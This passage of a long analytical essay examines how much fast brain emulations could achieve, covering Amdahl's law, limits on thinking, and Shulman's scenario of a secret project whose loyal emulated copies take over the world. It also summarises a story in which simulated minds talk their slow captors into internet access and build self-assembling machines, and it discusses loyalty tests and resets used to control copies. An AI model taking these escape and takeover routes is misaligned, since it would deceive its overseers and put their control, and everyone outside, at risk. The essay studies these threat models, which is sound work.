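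They would also depend on nobody switching them off. If a camera showed a technician ten seconds away from the main circuit breaker, the residents would have almost four months to think but very few ways to act. A motor could not bolt the door any faster than usual, and the technician would need several seconds to read a plea or an offer. The residents could not escape over the network either, because copying a single mind, which Cannell puts at about 10¹⁴ bytes, would take more than two hours over a 100-gigabit link.

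The residents would therefore have to arrange their protection in advance, with backup generators, guards, copies at other sites or a contract that the courts would enforce. All of these take days to years of clock time and need the co-operation of people or machines outside, so a society that had lost touch could not arrange them. A society that arranged them would already be influencing the outside world and would have to keep waiting for it.

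The same minds cannot be both completely cut off from the outside world and in control of it, but a society could divide the work. Most citizens might ignore the outside while a few envoys looked after the power supply, able to draw on a year of advice from home every half-minute of outside time. People outside would then face a very well-prepared negotiator, but they would control the society's electricity until it had its own supply, and power stations take years to build at any *k*.

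## A year of thinking in a single day

A proof in pure mathematics needs little except thought, but a power station also has to be built. Most work falls between the two, so how much a fast mind could get done in a clock year depends largely on how much of its work is thinking rather than waiting.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* approaches the question through a sealed room that the heroes of the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* use to train before battles. A year passes inside for each day outside, so anyone in the room has a *k* of 365. Branwen asks what people would do with such a room in real life and concludes that it would change surprisingly little.

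### The sealed room

The door opens once a day by the outside clock, so anyone who goes in stays for a year by the inside clock. They have to bring a year's food and their own source of electricity, and they have no doctor unless one agreed to be shut in too. Branwen compares the room to a prison harsher than any that exists.

It is also a bad place to do research. If a researcher's hard drive fails in the first month, she can't replace it for the other eleven. A question that a colleague outside could answer in a minute may hold up her project until the door opens. Engineers can't release a prototype and see how customers respond. With no outsiders to point out their mistakes, they might spend most of the year on a bad idea.

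Everyone inside also ages a year for each day that passes outside. A student who went in at 22 and earned four doctorates, at four years each, would come out sixteen days later aged 38. She could have earned the same degrees by the same age outside.

Branwen does find some uses for the room in races, where finishing early is worth a great deal. A phone company might pay its programmers to spend a year in the room fixing bugs, and a hedge fund might send in its analysts with a few disks of market data. The room would be less useful for computing, because a company could run 365 servers outside for a day instead of one server inside for a year. This fails only for calculations in which each step depends on the one before, such as a long simulation of a folding protein or an emulated brain.

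### Why an emulation would do better

Branwen suspects that people who see little value in speed are picturing a mind shut in the sealed room. He thinks an emulation at the same *k* would do much better, for four reasons. First, it could write to people outside at any time. If a colleague took an hour to reply, it would wait 15 subjective days, which is slow but better than waiting up to a year for the door to open. Second, the outside economy would supply its electricity and spare parts, so it would not need stockpiled supplies, which would make it affordable to run many fast minds together. Third, its operators could copy it, alter it or give it more hardware, while a person in the room would stay much the same. Fourth, it would not age, so it could earn the four doctorates without spending its most productive years on them.

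Uploads' freedom from ageing may have a limit. Hanson speculated that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, uploads might go mad or become less and less able to learn. At a *k* of 365, an upload would live through three hundred subjective years in about ten months of outside time.

The room also speeds up everything inside it, an advantage that Branwen does not count in his comparison. He notes that wine would mature by a year each day, and that biologists could keep monkeys in the room and finish a thirty-year study of ageing in a month. An emulation would have the library and telephone that the room lacks, but any wine or monkeys it studied would be outside, ageing at the usual rate.

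### Amdahl's law

Suppose the phone company's programmers come out after a day with a year's worth of repairs. The company still has to test the new code, review it and send it to customers, and none of that has become any faster. Branwen explains this with Amdahl's law, the same rule that lets slow chip factories hold back a speed explosion. If a share *p* of a job's original time speeds up by a factor of *k* and the rest does not speed up at all, then

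*total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)*

The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. As *k* grows, *p/k* approaches zero and the total speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*). With a *k* of 1,000,000, a job that is 90 per cent thinking gets done only about 10 times faster, and one that is 99 per cent thinking gets done about 100 times faster.

The table applies the law to four jobs. The durations are illustrative.

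| Job | Thinking | Waiting | *p* | Duration at *k* = 365 | Duration at *k* = 1,000,000 | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 2 years | 1 day | 0.999 | 3 days | 1 day | 731 |
| Writing a program and trying it out on users | 9 months | 3 months | 0.75 | 3 months | 3 months | 4 |
| Running a drug trial | 1 year | 4 years | 0.2 | 4 years | 4 years | 1.25 |
| Building a chip factory | 6 months | 2.5 years | 0.17 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 |

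For the three jobs outside mathematics, a *k* of 365 already brings nearly the whole benefit, and raising *k* to 1,000,000 would save at most another day on each. The highest possible speedup for the theorem falls from 731 to about 3 if the job includes a year for human referees to read the proof.

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, and extra thought can sometimes shorten it. A team with a year to plan for each day outside might design a trial that needs fewer patients, or reject weak drugs before anyone tests them. If thought makes the waiting *w* times shorter, the formula becomes

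*total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p)/w + p/k)*

Cutting the drug trial's wait from four years to two raises the highest possible speedup from 1.25 to 2.5, a gain that no increase in *k* alone could achieve.

### What holds thinking back

How far the wait can shrink depends on what causes it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five limits that he thinks would slow even AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates and 10 to 100 times faster than people. None of these limits depends on how the mind was made.

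The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and each experiment often has to wait for the result of the last. Researchers may also lack data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that being much cleverer would help them, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them grow rapidly. If the errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by ten days, while a thousand times more thought about the old measurements barely extends it. The last two limits are the laws of physics and people, who have laws and habits and may refuse to co-operate.

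Amodei expects these limits to slow thought badly at first, but he expects thinkers to find ways round some of them, for example by experimenting on cells instead of live animals. He also argues that biologists could often have made discoveries sooner if they had thought of them. They had known about CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He estimates that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. If he is right, thinking accounts for more of the time biology takes than its long experiments suggest.

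A critic in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei assumes AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster, without explaining why it would stop there. The objection may be fair for AI, but his estimates suit emulations rather well because emulations stay near human level by definition. In an interview quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei went further, doubting that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses. If he is right, a runaway AGI would have less of an advantage over merely fast minds than most writers on AI risk suppose, because both would spend much of their time waiting for the same experiments.

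### Ways round the wait

A fast mind could work on something else while it waits. At a *k* of 1,000, the nine months of programming in the table take about six and a half hours, so the programmer could write more than 300 other programs during the three months of user trials that follow. Each would still take three months to finish, but hundreds would finish together if someone could find hundreds of groups of users. Amdahl's law limits how soon a single job can end, not how many jobs a fast mind can keep going at once. Switching tasks would be very valuable to a software company but of little help in a race to complete one particular weapon or vaccine.

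Slowing down would spare an idle emulation the boredom, but the result would arrive no sooner.

It could also copy what it needs and work on the copy. Suppose an emulated programmer at a *k* of 1,000 wants to improve a popular program, and the volunteers who maintain it take a week to answer messages. She would wait 19 subjective years for each answer. But she could download the source code, spend a subjective year rewriting it, and publish a better version less than nine hours after she started. Her tests might still slow her down, because a test that keeps an ordinary computer busy for ten minutes would feel like a week.

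Copying works for anything that already exists as data, including most textbooks and programs, but not for what people know and have never written down. Hanson pointed out that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. At first most of an upload's colleagues would be ordinary humans, so it could master the textbooks in a day and still need months to learn the job. He thought very high speed might not be worth the hardware cost at that stage.

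Fast minds might use small bodies to speed up physical work. A short limb doesn't have to travel as far as a long one, so it can complete each movement sooner. Hanson calculated that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times faster than ours, with a brain in its head that kept pace. The speedup matches the difference in height, since a person 1.8 metres tall is about 260 times taller. He assumed tiny mechanical computers that nobody has built yet. The body would use about 16 watts, nearly as much as a human brain, and would have so little surface to lose heat from that it would glow in air, so its owner might prefer to live underwater.

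Such bodies could assemble small parts or run a miniature laboratory at great speed, but they could not make a patient's liver break down a drug any sooner. They would also be much less useful in a building made for people. Their strides would be 260 times quicker but 260 times shorter, so they would walk no faster than we do, and crossing a 100-metre factory floor would feel like a five-hour hike. Strength depends on the cross-section of a muscle, so a body with muscles as good as ours would be nearly 70,000 times weaker and could lift less than a gram. Fast minds would have to rebuild industry at a smaller scale to get the full benefit, and large, slow factories would have to build the first small ones.

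### Learning from very little

All of this assumes that a fast mind often has to wait for new facts. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) challenges that assumption. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the talent of an Einstein. One night the stars start to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after about seven weeks, when people have recorded 4,194,304 of them, or roughly half a megabyte.

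Scientists study the message for ten years and decide that it is probably a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Then a second picture arrives, and ten years later a third, and from the differences they work out how the objects move. Over the following millennia they realise that the senders are slow, rather stupid beings and that the Earth is probably a simulation on the senders' computer. They learn how the senders think and talk them into granting internet access. Then they break into laboratory computers and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials, from which microscopic machines assemble themselves. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people on Earth, which implies a *k* of about 60 billion.

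Yudkowsky wrote the story for people who object that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees that there is a limit but thinks it is extremely generous. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. To pick out one theory from a number of equally likely ones, a reasoner therefore needs

*bits needed ≥ log₂(number of theories)*

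Thirty bits are enough in principle to choose between a billion theories, and the first picture contains over four million bits. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very wastefully. He thinks a perfect reasoner with a webcam would consider general relativity a possibility by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

But the formula gives only a minimum, which a reasoner reaches only if each new bit divides the remaining theories evenly. Yudkowsky notes that a bit carries no information about anything it is not correlated with. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling one metre differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, far too little for a webcam to show. The reasoner might think of general relativity, but it would need other observations to confirm the theory, so it is limited more by which data it has than by how much.

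The story's details support this. After ten years of work by the best minds on Earth, two theories of the first picture remain. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out one of them. The third picture forces a major revision of the other.

The people on Earth also have advantages other than speed that help them win. Yudkowsky stresses that they are cleverer than the senders, and they have a whole civilisation working on the problem. Once online, they read the results of experiments the senders had already done and find a laboratory that will make molecules to order. As far as the story tells, their machines work the first time. Emulations, by contrast, would have captors as clever as themselves, who could guess what a prisoner might try.

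*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous AI researcher, argues that people who imagine impossible inferences from almost no data misunderstand how learning works. *On zero knowledge intelligence* gives DNA as an example of data that may be insufficient. Nobody has built an organism from its DNA alone, and much of what is needed to make one may lie in the living cells that read the DNA. Someone with only the DNA sequence might think about it for a million years and still lack the rest.

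An emulated scientist would at least start with far more than half a megabyte, since it would have a lifetime of memories and could read everything in print. What it could achieve by thought alone depends on how much people have missed in the existing data.

### What AI has sped up so far

AI systems now do large amounts of intellectual work quickly, and their record gives some idea of where fast thinking is enough. They are not emulations, and they have abilities that no single person has, so the comparison is useful mainly for showing which jobs still had to wait for something other than thinking.

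Mathematical research rarely has to wait for the outside world. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro service. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing publishable on more than nine in ten, even though those needed no new observations either.

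Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a claim from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the proof to October 18. By the next day there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People take longer to understand such results, and the company, which calls the manuscripts "raw research data", has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. A fast mind could use a theorem without waiting for those groups, but people trying to follow what it was doing would have to wait.

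Biology has a sharper divide between fast analysis and slow experiments. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026), thousands of AI agents took 32 minutes to analyse data from millions of mouse brain cells and suggest how certain genes might work. The data came from experiments that other people had already done, and scientists now have to test the suggestions. Amodei estimates that animal experiments take months or more.

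The best measurements come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopters with the full set of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 180 per cent more batches of changes, worked on 50 per cent more projects, and released 30 per cent more finished software. The gain shrank at each stage because people still had to review the code and decide what to release.

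Demirer and colleagues express this with an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is low. For a single stage, with code *x* and human effort *h* both starting at 1, the standard formula is then

*output = 1 / ∛(a/x³ + (1 − a)/h³)*

where *a* is the weight given to code. Without the cubes and the cube root, this would be Amdahl's law. If *a* is one half, an unlimited supply of code doubles output under Amdahl's law but raises it by only 26 per cent here. Amdahl's law may therefore be too optimistic about work in which people have to deal with everything the fast part produces.

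Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps had not risen. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users need time to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer blames ways of working designed before AI and suggests that companies move staff to the later stages, where work now accumulates.

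Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. They do not think the delays are permanent. Clinical trials take years partly because of rules that people could rewrite, and Kapoor and colleagues ask what stops drug companies from doing more testing by computer simulation. They cite Amodei's forecast of a century of progress within a few years as an example of ignoring such obstacles, which is a little unfair because Amodei listed five of them.

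Employers can also remove delays caused by people, unlike those caused by nature, by replacing the people. Branwen points out that as machines get faster, the human share of the time approaches 100 per cent, and the reward for replacing the human grows with it. If a company's machines write a program in an hour and its staff take a week to approve it, an emulated reviewer at a *k* of 1,000 could do the same week's reviewing in ten minutes. The company might prefer the emulation even if it were slightly worse at the job. But the week of review also gives people outside the company time to notice a mistake and stop it. A drug company can't speed up its trials this way, because they depend on how quickly patients' bodies respond, unless regulators agree to approve drugs without testing them on patients.

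## A secret project staffed by fast copies

Improving the software that runs an emulation involves much less waiting than a drug trial, because the product and the test subjects are both programs. Once the first emulation works, the engineers can be programs too. In November 2008 Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that a project in this position could go from a working emulation to control of the world before any rival caught up.

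He was replying to Hanson in an online debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation as soon as a billion dollars would buy a 1 per cent chance of success. He could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead, since news of what worked would leak. He thought the winners might become extremely rich and their country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but he did not expect anyone to take over the world.

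### Engineers who copy themselves

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman 2008) starts from the moment when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer earns. From then on, the project no longer needs to recruit. If it lacks an expert in some field, it can run one of its emulated engineers at high speed until he has learnt the field, then make as many copies of him as its computers will hold. A billion-dollar project might have employed a few thousand people of mixed ability. With a large share of a rich country's server farms, it could run millions of copies of the best of them. If the copies find a way to run an emulation on half the hardware, the same computers will hold twice as many engineers.

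Shulman describes this loop with three quantities. The stock of research, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into emulation design. The hardware, *h*, stays fixed in the short run. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much research the project has done. Research then accumulates at the rate

*ds/dt = h × e(s)*

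Shulman did not specify *e(s)*, and a puzzled reader asked whether someone could explain the passage with equations. A simple assumption is that efficiency rises as a power of past research:

*e(s) = c × sᵇ*

If *b* is 1, doubling the research doubles the number of emulations the hardware can run. If *b* is 0.5, that takes four times the research. Starting from a stock *s₀*, the solution is

*s¹⁻ᵇ = s₀¹⁻ᵇ + (1 − b) × h × c × t*

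for every *b* except 1. When *b* is exactly 1, research grows exponentially. Each doubling of *s* takes 2¹⁻ᵇ times as long as the one before, so growth slows if *b* is below 1 and keeps a steady pace at 1. Above 1, *s* becomes infinite on a particular date, as in Solomonoff's equations.

Suppose human engineers have put in 20,000 researcher-years by the time emulation becomes cheap, and the project's computers can run 20,000 emulated engineers. The emulated engineers would match all of that work in one year. The table shows how the loop would then develop.

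| *b* | First doubling of research | Each later doubling | Time until emulations are 1,000 times cheaper to run | The same with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 41 per cent longer than the last | 2,000 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 8 months | as long as the last | 6.9 years | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 29 per cent shorter than the last | 1.8 years | 9 weeks |

Shulman wrote that much less hardware than steady doubling requires would make progress "slow to a crawl", and that ten times more would bring "an immediate explosion". This is only partly right for this choice of *e(s)*. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it cannot turn a slowing loop into a runaway. The speedup still matters a great deal in a race. If the project is a year ahead and *b* is 1.5, its rivals arrive before it can finish on the smaller computers, but on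 the larger ones it finishes ten months before they arrive.

Nobody knows what *b* would be for brain emulation, and it would probably fall as the work went on. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost by several factors of ten fairly easily, because the first emulation would include a lot of needless detail, and then to find further savings hard. Yudkowsky doubted even the early savings unless the engineers understood how the brain's software works, and he added that engineers who understood it could also improve the minds themselves. By the time engineers had cut the cost a thousandfold, they might therefore be improving the minds as well as speeding them up.

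The equation also leaves out experiments. Engineers have to run test emulations to check that a shortcut has not damaged the mind, and these tests use computing power that could otherwise run the engineers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes one economic model of AI research in which even an unlimited supply of researchers speeds up progress only about 30 times if computing power stays fixed.

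### Speed compared with numbers

Shulman's equations, like Solomonoff's, give the same result for many ordinary engineers as for a few fast ones. In real research, though, extra people cannot fully make up for a lack of speed. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk he gave with Shulman, Sandberg (2010) says that 10,000 people probably cannot do in one year what 1,000 people can do in ten. Some insights depend on earlier ones, and experimenters have to wait for their results.

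A secret project favours speed over numbers. Hardware that runs 10,000 engineers at a *k* of 1 could instead run 1,000 at a *k* of 10, if the chips are fast enough, giving each engineer ten subjective years per clock year. Their experiments could run just as fast, because the subjects are also emulations. At a *k* of 1,000, watching a modified mind for a subjective month to see whether it stays sane would take 43 minutes of clock time.

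In his most vivid example, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine fitting a hundred years of studying the relevant work into eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each run a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether those copies could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month.

A hundred years contain about 877,000 hours, so the student needs a *k* of about 110,000 to fit them into eight hours. Copying could not replace speed at this stage, because a million people who read for eight hours each would learn only a day's worth apiece. Once the student has finished, copying the student produces a million experts. Over the next month, each expert lives through 83 years, so together they do 83 million years of work, compared with 83,000 at ordinary speed.

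Running a million minds at a *k* of 1,000 would take as much processing as running a billion at ordinary speed. With a fairly detailed model and today's AI chips, they would draw ten times as much power as humanity uses. Computers as efficient as the brain would reduce this to 20 gigawatts. If the model takes one-millisecond steps, the speed of light would limit the student's own computer to a width of 2.7 metres.

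Speed matters less in Shulman's main post, where most of the power comes from the number of copies. The millions of copies on the state's server farms run at ordinary speed, and he mentions high speed mainly as a way for an emulation to learn a new field before it is copied.

Speed does more to lengthen a lead. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a future race had emulations running at a *k* of 1,000, a four-year lead would give them 4,000 years of subjective time. Salamon finds this hopeful because the leader could use the time to make AI safe, but a leader who wanted to rule the world could use it for that instead.

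### Finding computers and keeping the secret

A government could give its project the computers. Shulman thought it absurd to suppose that officials who learnt of a private firm's success would leave the firm alone, and he expected them to seize the technology under national security laws. But he also described how a firm that stayed hidden might earn money. Its emulations could write music, books and computer games, which it would sell online through a company it had bought, or they could staff phone sex lines. The emulations would never leave the building, so nobody could steal them.

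The firm could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives anonymously and ask for time on their servers. To prove that it had fast emulated minds, it would reply to a request at once with a long, original text. An essay that takes a person eight hours would take 29 seconds at a *k* of 1,000. This demonstration has stopped being convincing since 2008, because any chatbot can now do the same.

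Shulman pointed out that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or years. But the forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project is unlikely to reach a human emulation without leaks. Long before researchers could emulate a whole brain, they would have partial emulations, such as accurate models of single neurons or patches of cortex, and AI developers would want to use them. The size of its staff would also reveal the project. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation worldwide, so a project with thousands of engineers would be several times larger than the whole field.

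But rivals could know for years that the project was trying to emulate a brain, as long as they did not know that it had succeeded and how cheaply. In the fastest case in the table, the project would need to keep that secret for nine weeks.

### From a server farm to a singleton

In the debate, Shulman also sketched how a leading state could turn such a project into a singleton. Officials would choose a few highly intelligent, expert and loyal people and scan only them. They would then test the emulations' loyalty more thoroughly than they could test a living person's, by staging temptations, inspecting the software directly, and pushing some copies until they break.

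The state puts the copies that pass to work on its servers. Some drive military robots and vehicles, and others watch the human population, so the state no longer has to fear a revolt. Its nuclear weapons hold off foreign powers, as they do today. Meanwhile, other copies, running a thousand or a million times faster than humans, do billions of person-years of research. The state regularly resets its emulations to saved versions, and has earlier versions check whether anything the later ones learnt has changed their values. After "a period of days" the copies build new infrastructure very quickly and extend their control to the rest of the planet.

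That last step is the weakest. Research may take days, but building factories, robots and armies takes longer, and the copies would have to start with whatever the state already owned. Elsewhere in the debate, Shulman imagines automated factories, built with molecular machinery, that double in number in much less than a week. The timetable makes sense if such factories are possible, but otherwise foreign governments have years to notice and respond.

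Returning to saved versions also takes away much of the benefit of speed. A copy at a *k* of 1,000 that goes back to its starting state every subjective month does so every 43 minutes by the outside clock. It can leave notes for its successor, but it never gets decades of unbroken thought. The state could let a few minds run for longer and test them afterwards. If the student who had studied for a century came out with changed loyalties, the state would have lost only eight hours. But it can rely less on its researchers the more freely they develop.

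The state in Shulman's scenario knows its emulations unusually well and keeps them under control, and the danger is to everyone outside the project. This differs from the fear of a runaway AGI, which is that its makers may not know its goals or be able to stop it.

### Copies that act as one organism

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman extends the idea of loyal copies to "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as worker ants do for the colony.

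Such a group would have a large economic advantage. It could save the state of a worker when she was rested and focused, then load a copy of her for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best pupil and delete the others. Emulations who minded being deleted would refuse such work, and in a competitive market they might not earn enough to pay for their hardware.

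A project needs to find only a few people willing to accept deletion, since it can copy them. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned towards believing, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, provided that a copy from the evening before carries on. The survey did not cover dying so that a sibling copy could live, which many of these jobs would require.

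Shulman's most alarming example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would never choose this, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, the losses would be no different from its routine deletion of copies, and it could replace the dead as it built new computers. This assumes that its chip factories and saved copies survive, but a sensible enemy would target those first.

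The same habits could help keep the peace. Two rival states could form inspection teams from copies of both sides' officials and send them everywhere to look for forbidden weapons. The inspectors would be reset to a saved state after each visit, so neither side would need to fear that they would carry its secrets home. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, whether by conquest or by treaty. That raises the risk of a world government with terrible values, but lowers the risk of unrestrained competition, in which emulations might give up anything humans value for a small gain in output.

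None of this depends on high speed. Loyal copies who accept deletion would be just as united at a *k* of 1, and a state could staff an army or a police force with them.

### Profits, loans and quarrels

Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic mistake about costs. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run, and other firms would pay $100 an hour for him. If the project uses him for its own research, it gives up the $100 an hour it could earn by renting him out, which is an opportunity cost. Its research is no cheaper than that of a rival who rents the same engineer. Hanson added that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would merge into vast co-operatives to get it, but that conglomerates often do better when they split up.

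Shulman replied that the project could not safely rent its engineers out. Once a copy leaked, everyone could run it and its price would fall to the cost of the hardware. Even a firm that cared only about profit would therefore keep its monopoly while it improved the product. This is hard to reconcile with his own plan to sell books and phone calls from emulations that never leave the building, because a project that can do that gives up income when it does research instead. But ten million new engineers could not all earn 100 dollars an hour at once, so Hanson's objection is strong while the project has a few thousand copies and weakens as their number grows.

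James Miller, another economist in the debate, argued that a rival with a worse design could still borrow as much money as it wanted, as long as lenders expected it to make a profit eventually. The leader's extra income would then give it no financial advantage. Shulman answered that lenders have to believe that the courts will enforce their contracts, and that a firm asking for loans would attract the government's attention. A borrower that succeeded in a secret intelligence explosion would also be beyond the reach of any court. Borrowing also wouldn't give the rival more time, and Miller assumed that it would need plenty of both time and money to catch up. At a *k* of 1,000, each week it takes gives the leader's engineers another 19 years.

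Hanson also doubted that the copies would stick together. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. A firm that wants profits will scan people who stay sane and can do well-paid work, and such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Yudkowsky could not believe that a large population of fast minds with ordinary human drives would let slower people trade them as property for more than a week of outside time.

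Shulman replied that saved states would stop the copies from drifting apart, and that the copies would know how dangerous a split could be. He also pointed out that in Hanson's own forecast of a market economy, owners regularly delete whole groups of emulations whose skills are out of date. Shulman argued that if owners can get millions of copies to accept this, a government could control copies well enough to build a singleton, and that otherwise the emulations will take the owners' property.

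Hanson thought many outcomes were possible between those two. Owners could replace emulations gradually so that the emulations never had a good moment to rebel, or promise them a cheap retirement at low speed. He wrote that lenders already repossess cars and employers check job records, and that neither leads to tyranny. His examples show that a society can control workers without a dictator. But in Shulman's scenario, the state has to keep a small, hand-picked staff loyal for a few weeks or months, which is much easier than keeping order in a whole economy.

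### Whether the story presumes a war

Hanson disagreed most with Shulman about motives. He said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and made sense only if everyone expected a fight to the death. He argued that emulation would make work cheaper, unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only in war. Most firms that invent something cheaper sell it, and most countries that fall behind buy it. In a later post, *Total Tech Wars*, he warned that such a war is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it begins as soon as a large enough group believes in it. Loose talk about a race for emulation could therefore help start a war.

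Shulman claimed that "states with no material interests in peace will tend to be less peaceful", though he denied thinking peace impossible. Today, a government that treats foreigners badly loses trade with them, and one that mistreats its own people loses their taxes. Once emulations can do every job for less than it costs to feed a person, these material reasons to treat people well disappear, although moral ones remain. Shulman also thought that a state able to disarm all the others safely would usually do so, and that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm. He wanted treaties and inspections in advance, which would also reduce the fear that worried Hanson.

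Shulman needs to assume only that one government has a large lead and is frightened of losing it, not that everyone wants a war. Hanson's business examples do not cover that case well, since a firm that undercuts its competitors usually cannot disarm them. Hanson partly conceded that such a lead was possible. He expected a fairly smooth change if scanning and cell models were ready well before computers became cheap. But he agreed that if one group found the last piece of the model when computers were already far cheaper than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth. A group that saw itself in a total war might then turn that wealth into "an overwhelming military advantage".

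### Whether the first emulation would be fast

Both men therefore thought that a lot depended on which technology arrived last. If computing comes last, the first emulation will need the most expensive machine its makers can afford, leaving no computing power for extra speed or copies. If scanning or modelling comes last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and the project will have computing power to spare, which Sandberg and Shulman call a hardware overhang. The project could use it for speed or copies as soon as the first emulation worked.

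Miller expected no overhang. He imagined a group spending $300 million to rent computers at off-peak times and getting an emulation that thinks at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then see what was coming years before emulations were cheap enough to matter. That would rule out a surprise, but he feared it would start a race between the American and Chinese governments.

Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Each simulation randomly chose the level of detail an emulation needs, a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a curve for the price of computing that eventually levels off. It also chose a date within the next 30 years for serious work on scanning to begin. Scanning then took about ten years on average, while the time needed to turn scans into a working model was much less predictable. Emulation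 arrived once scanning and the model were ready and the necessary hardware was affordable.

In a fifth of these futures, computers never became good enough. In the rest, emulation arrived before 2064 half the time and before 2040 only 2.4 per cent of the time. Computing was the last part to be ready in 56 per cent of cases, modelling in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

Sandberg measured the overhang by asking how many emulations a million dollars would run at ordinary speed on the day of arrival. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the answer is between a thousandth and one, so the project's whole budget buys a single mind at a *k* of 1. If the price of computing then halves every two years, the same money will buy a *k* of 1,000 after 20 years. After 60 years, it will buy the billion minds' worth of processing in Shulman's example. Better software could shorten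 both waits, but rivals and governments would have years to prepare. Sandberg adds that they would also have had warning from emulations of smaller animals.

When scanning or modelling comes last, the number can be huge. About half of the futures fall below 1,000, but the upper quarter reaches several billion and the upper tenth reaches 10¹⁶. A project with a billion dollars would need this number to be about a million to run Shulman's million fast copies. The most extreme cases occur when the brain proves simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes late. A late breakthrough in modelling might also surprise everyone after decades of little apparent progress. If scanning is the last obstacle, a few scanned people might become the templates for most emulations, which would make Shulman's united clans more likely.

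The proportions depend heavily on how the price of computing behaves.

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival, if it arrives | Which technology comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Growth levels off (main data) | 2064 | Computing 56%, modelling 35%, scanning 8% |
| Growth levels off (older data) | 2059 | Modelling 51%, computing 32%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | Usually computing, with mild overhangs |

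Sandberg says to take his predictions with "a great deal of salt", because many of the inputs are his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for estimating the odds that the first emulation will be fast.

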